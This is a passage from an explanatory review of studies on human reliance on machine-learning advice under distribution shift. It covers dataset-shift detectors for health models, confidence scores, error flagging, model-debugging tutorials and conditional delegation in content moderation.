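For such data, a statistical detector has to provide the warning. Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) tried several detectors on three health models in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*. The models classified images of skin lesions, recordings of breathing, and motion-sensor readings for signs of Parkinson's disease.

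One detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a group, allowing for how the group is spread out. Let f be the list of numbers that a neural network computes internally for a new input, μ the average of those lists for one class of training examples, and Σ their covariance, which describes how the numbers vary together. Then

squared distance = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

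The detector computes this distance for every class and flags the input if even the nearest class is far away. A second detector, based on Gram matrices, checks whether the correlations between the network's internal features stay within the range found in training. Park and colleagues set the cut-off for each detector so that 95% of in-distribution cases would pass.

Both detectors caught at least 95% of inputs that had nothing to do with the task, such as photographs of faces given to the skin model, which classified every face as a vascular lesion. A user could have spotted most of those mistakes without help. The results varied much more on new data of the right general type.

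| New data | Model's accuracy on familiar data | Model's accuracy on new data | Flagged by Mahalanobis detector | Flagged by Gram detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skin lesions from another image collection | 92.1% | 74.0% | 10% | 26% |
| Breathing recorded with another stethoscope | 78.5% | 2.1% | 46% | 42% |
| Healthy people imitating Parkinson's symptoms | 82.0% | 26.7% | 98% | 99% |

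The breathing model was wrong on almost all the new recordings, yet more than half of those recordings passed both detectors. Even if every recording it got right passed the Mahalanobis detector, it would be right on fewer than 4% of the recordings that passed that detector.

False alarms matter too. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 cases are out-of-distribution, and that a detector catches 26% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 71 cases, 45 of which are ordinary. It will miss the other 74 out-of-distribution cases, and a system that also endorsed the model's advice in unflagged cases would encourage users to trust it in all 74. With a detector this weak, endorsements look riskier than warnings, because a system that only warns doesn't recommend the advice in the cases it misses.

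A detector can also flag some people's cases more often than others'. Park and colleagues point out that if developers trained a skin model only on pale skin, the detector may flag photographs from users with darker skin. The flag would be correct, since the training data included no such photographs, but those users would get no usable advice.

Park and colleagues converted the detector's output into a "confidence score" from 0 to 100 and showed it to 192 people recruited online. Each person saw 24 hypothetical test results, half with the score and half without. High scores raised people's trust in a result and low scores lowered it. The scores also affected whether people said they would make a medical decision based on the result, but this effect was smaller.

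Participants learned something about the kinds of input the model could handle. Given five examples of each data type, they picked the ones they expected to get a high score. The average overlap between their choices and the correct ones was 0.75 for images, 0.66 for sound and 0.64 for motion data, where 1 is a perfect match.

None of these outcomes measures reliance directly. Nobody in the study made a diagnosis that could be right or wrong, so the results can't show whether low scores led people to reject right advice as well as wrong advice. The score's name is also misleading, because a user could easily read 95 as a 95% chance that the diagnosis is right. The score measures only how closely the input resembles the training data. With the Mahalanobis detector, about 90% of the skin images from the other collection would have scored 90 or more, but the model was right on only 74% of that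 collection.

People leave some errors uncorrected even when every error is flagged. In Harris and colleagues' animal-picture experiment, a yellow border marked all five errors in each round. Participants corrected an average of 4.57 of them when the errors involved cats and dogs, and 4.25 when they involved other animals. Harris and colleagues say this difference is small and may be spurious, but they also suggest that participants who saw the other animals may have become complacent because the model flagged every one of those animals.

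Participants also rejected some right answers. They finished with about seven wrong labels on average, and only about three of those can be model errors that they failed to correct. The other four or so, out of fifty, must be labels that the model had right and the participant changed. Some people wrote that they dealt only with the yellow borders, while others checked every picture because they did not trust the model. The first strategy works well when the flag catches every error, but it would be dangerous with the breathing model.

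Harris and colleagues cite earlier work by an overlapping team as evidence that such flags help at all. In that work, people performed better and decided faster with a model that reported low confidence on its errors than with one that reported high confidence on everything.

### Teaching people about the model's limits

Teaching might help people when no detector is available. After their covariate-shift experiment, Chiang and Yin studied tutorials for people without technical training (*Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, 2022). However, someone who has learned that models do worse on unfamiliar cases still has to recognise such a case.

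Practice at finding a particular model's mistakes could teach people more concretely where it is weak. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. Participants answered first, then saw the model's advice and the words that had influenced it, which were highlighted. They judged ten reviews, worked through eight practice reviews, and then judged ten more. The model was right on eight reviews in each set of ten.

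Three groups debugged the model on eight practice reviews. They corrected the highlighting where they thought it was misleading, said whether the advice was right, and then received feedback on both. A control group judged the same reviews without feedback.

After debugging, people switched to the model's answer in 28% of disagreements, down from 34%, but their reliance did not become more selective. When they were wrong at first and the model was right, they switched 30% of the time, down from 38%. When they were right at first and the model was wrong, they kept their answer 61% of the time, down from 64%, although each person saw only two wrong predictions per set. Accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, the only one of these changes that was statistically significant across the three debugging groups as a whole.

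Debugging may not have caused all of this. He and colleagues found no significant differences when they compared the changes across conditions. Sessions also lasted 51 minutes on average, so participants may have been tired by the second set. Still, there is no sign that the exercise helped.

He and colleagues suspect that seeing the model's weaknesses early made people reluctant to rely on it. Switching fell most, from 39% to 29%, in the group that saw the worst examples first, but the order of the examples made no significant difference. The practice reviews may also have made the model look worse than it was, because it was wrong on half of them but on only a fifth of the test reviews.

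More fundamentally, the exercise was best suited to reducing excessive trust, but these participants trusted the model too little even before practising. They thought it had been right on about six of the ten reviews, when it had been right on eight. The study also had no distribution shift, so participants could not learn to associate the model's mistakes with a particular kind of case. An exercise to teach this would need to include both familiar and unfamiliar cases and show how the model does on each.

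### Deciding in advance where to use the model

People can also decide, before a model gives any advice, which kinds of cases to use it on. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* tested this with 240 crowdworkers who acted as content moderators. Each chose at least ten keywords, and the system would report a comment only if the comment contained one of them and the model predicted that it was toxic.

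Half the participants worked with Wikipedia comments and half with the out-of-distribution Reddit comments. They could search for a word and read the comments that contained it. Most of them also saw the model's predictions for those comments, but not how accurate the model was. A control group on each site wrote rules that reported every comment containing a keyword, without using the model.

A rule for choosing which comments the model should judge can work well even if it would be a poor rule for reporting comments directly. Reporting every Wikipedia comment that contains "you" would make no sense, but delegating those comments to the model worked well because it could usually distinguish personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word.

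The main outcome was precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic. On both sites, the participants' rules were more precise than the model alone. On Wikipedia they were also more precise than the manual rules, so people and the model together did better than either alone, which is called complementary performance. On Reddit, where the model was weaker, the participants' rules were no more precise than the manual rules, so moderators would have done as well without delegating to the model.

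Showing some participants a list of the fifteen words that most often influenced the model's predictions made matters worse on Reddit, where their combined rules were significantly less precise than the manual ones. Many seem to have copied words from the list without checking them carefully, including a common swear word that often appears in harmless Reddit comments.

Participants' confidence in the model and in the rules they had written did not differ significantly between the two sites. Different people rated each site, so this is only weak evidence, but it suggests that reading the model's predictions did not make its poorer performance on Reddit obvious. Participants' rules still improved the model's precision, so people may be able to find where a model works fairly well without realising how weak it is overall.

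Precision does not measure how much correct advice the rules discard. Suppose a model reports 1,000 comments, 600 of them toxic. Rules that keep 300 of these reports, 240 of them correct, raise precision from 60% to 80% but discard 360 correct reports. The researchers deliberately gave little weight to missed toxic comments because volunteer moderators have limited time and already ignore comments that fall outside their rules. A hospital could not give so little weight to missed diagnoses.

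The Reddit participants also had an advantage many users lack, because they wrote their rules after the shift and could search thousands of the new comments. Rules written before a shift could fail along with the model. The researchers did not test what happens as the data keep changing, though they note that moderators often update their manual rules.

The same approach could work outside content moderation. The researchers suggest that judges could specify when to see a prediction of reoffending and when to hide it. If developers disclosed that a model had learned only from defendants aged 25 or over, a court could hide its predictions for younger ones without a detector or extra training for judges. In Liu and colleagues' ICPSR task, this would have sacrificed almost no accuracy, because people working alone were about as accurate as the model on younger defendants. But hiding the predictions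 for short biographies would have been a mistake, because the model was still right more often than people were.
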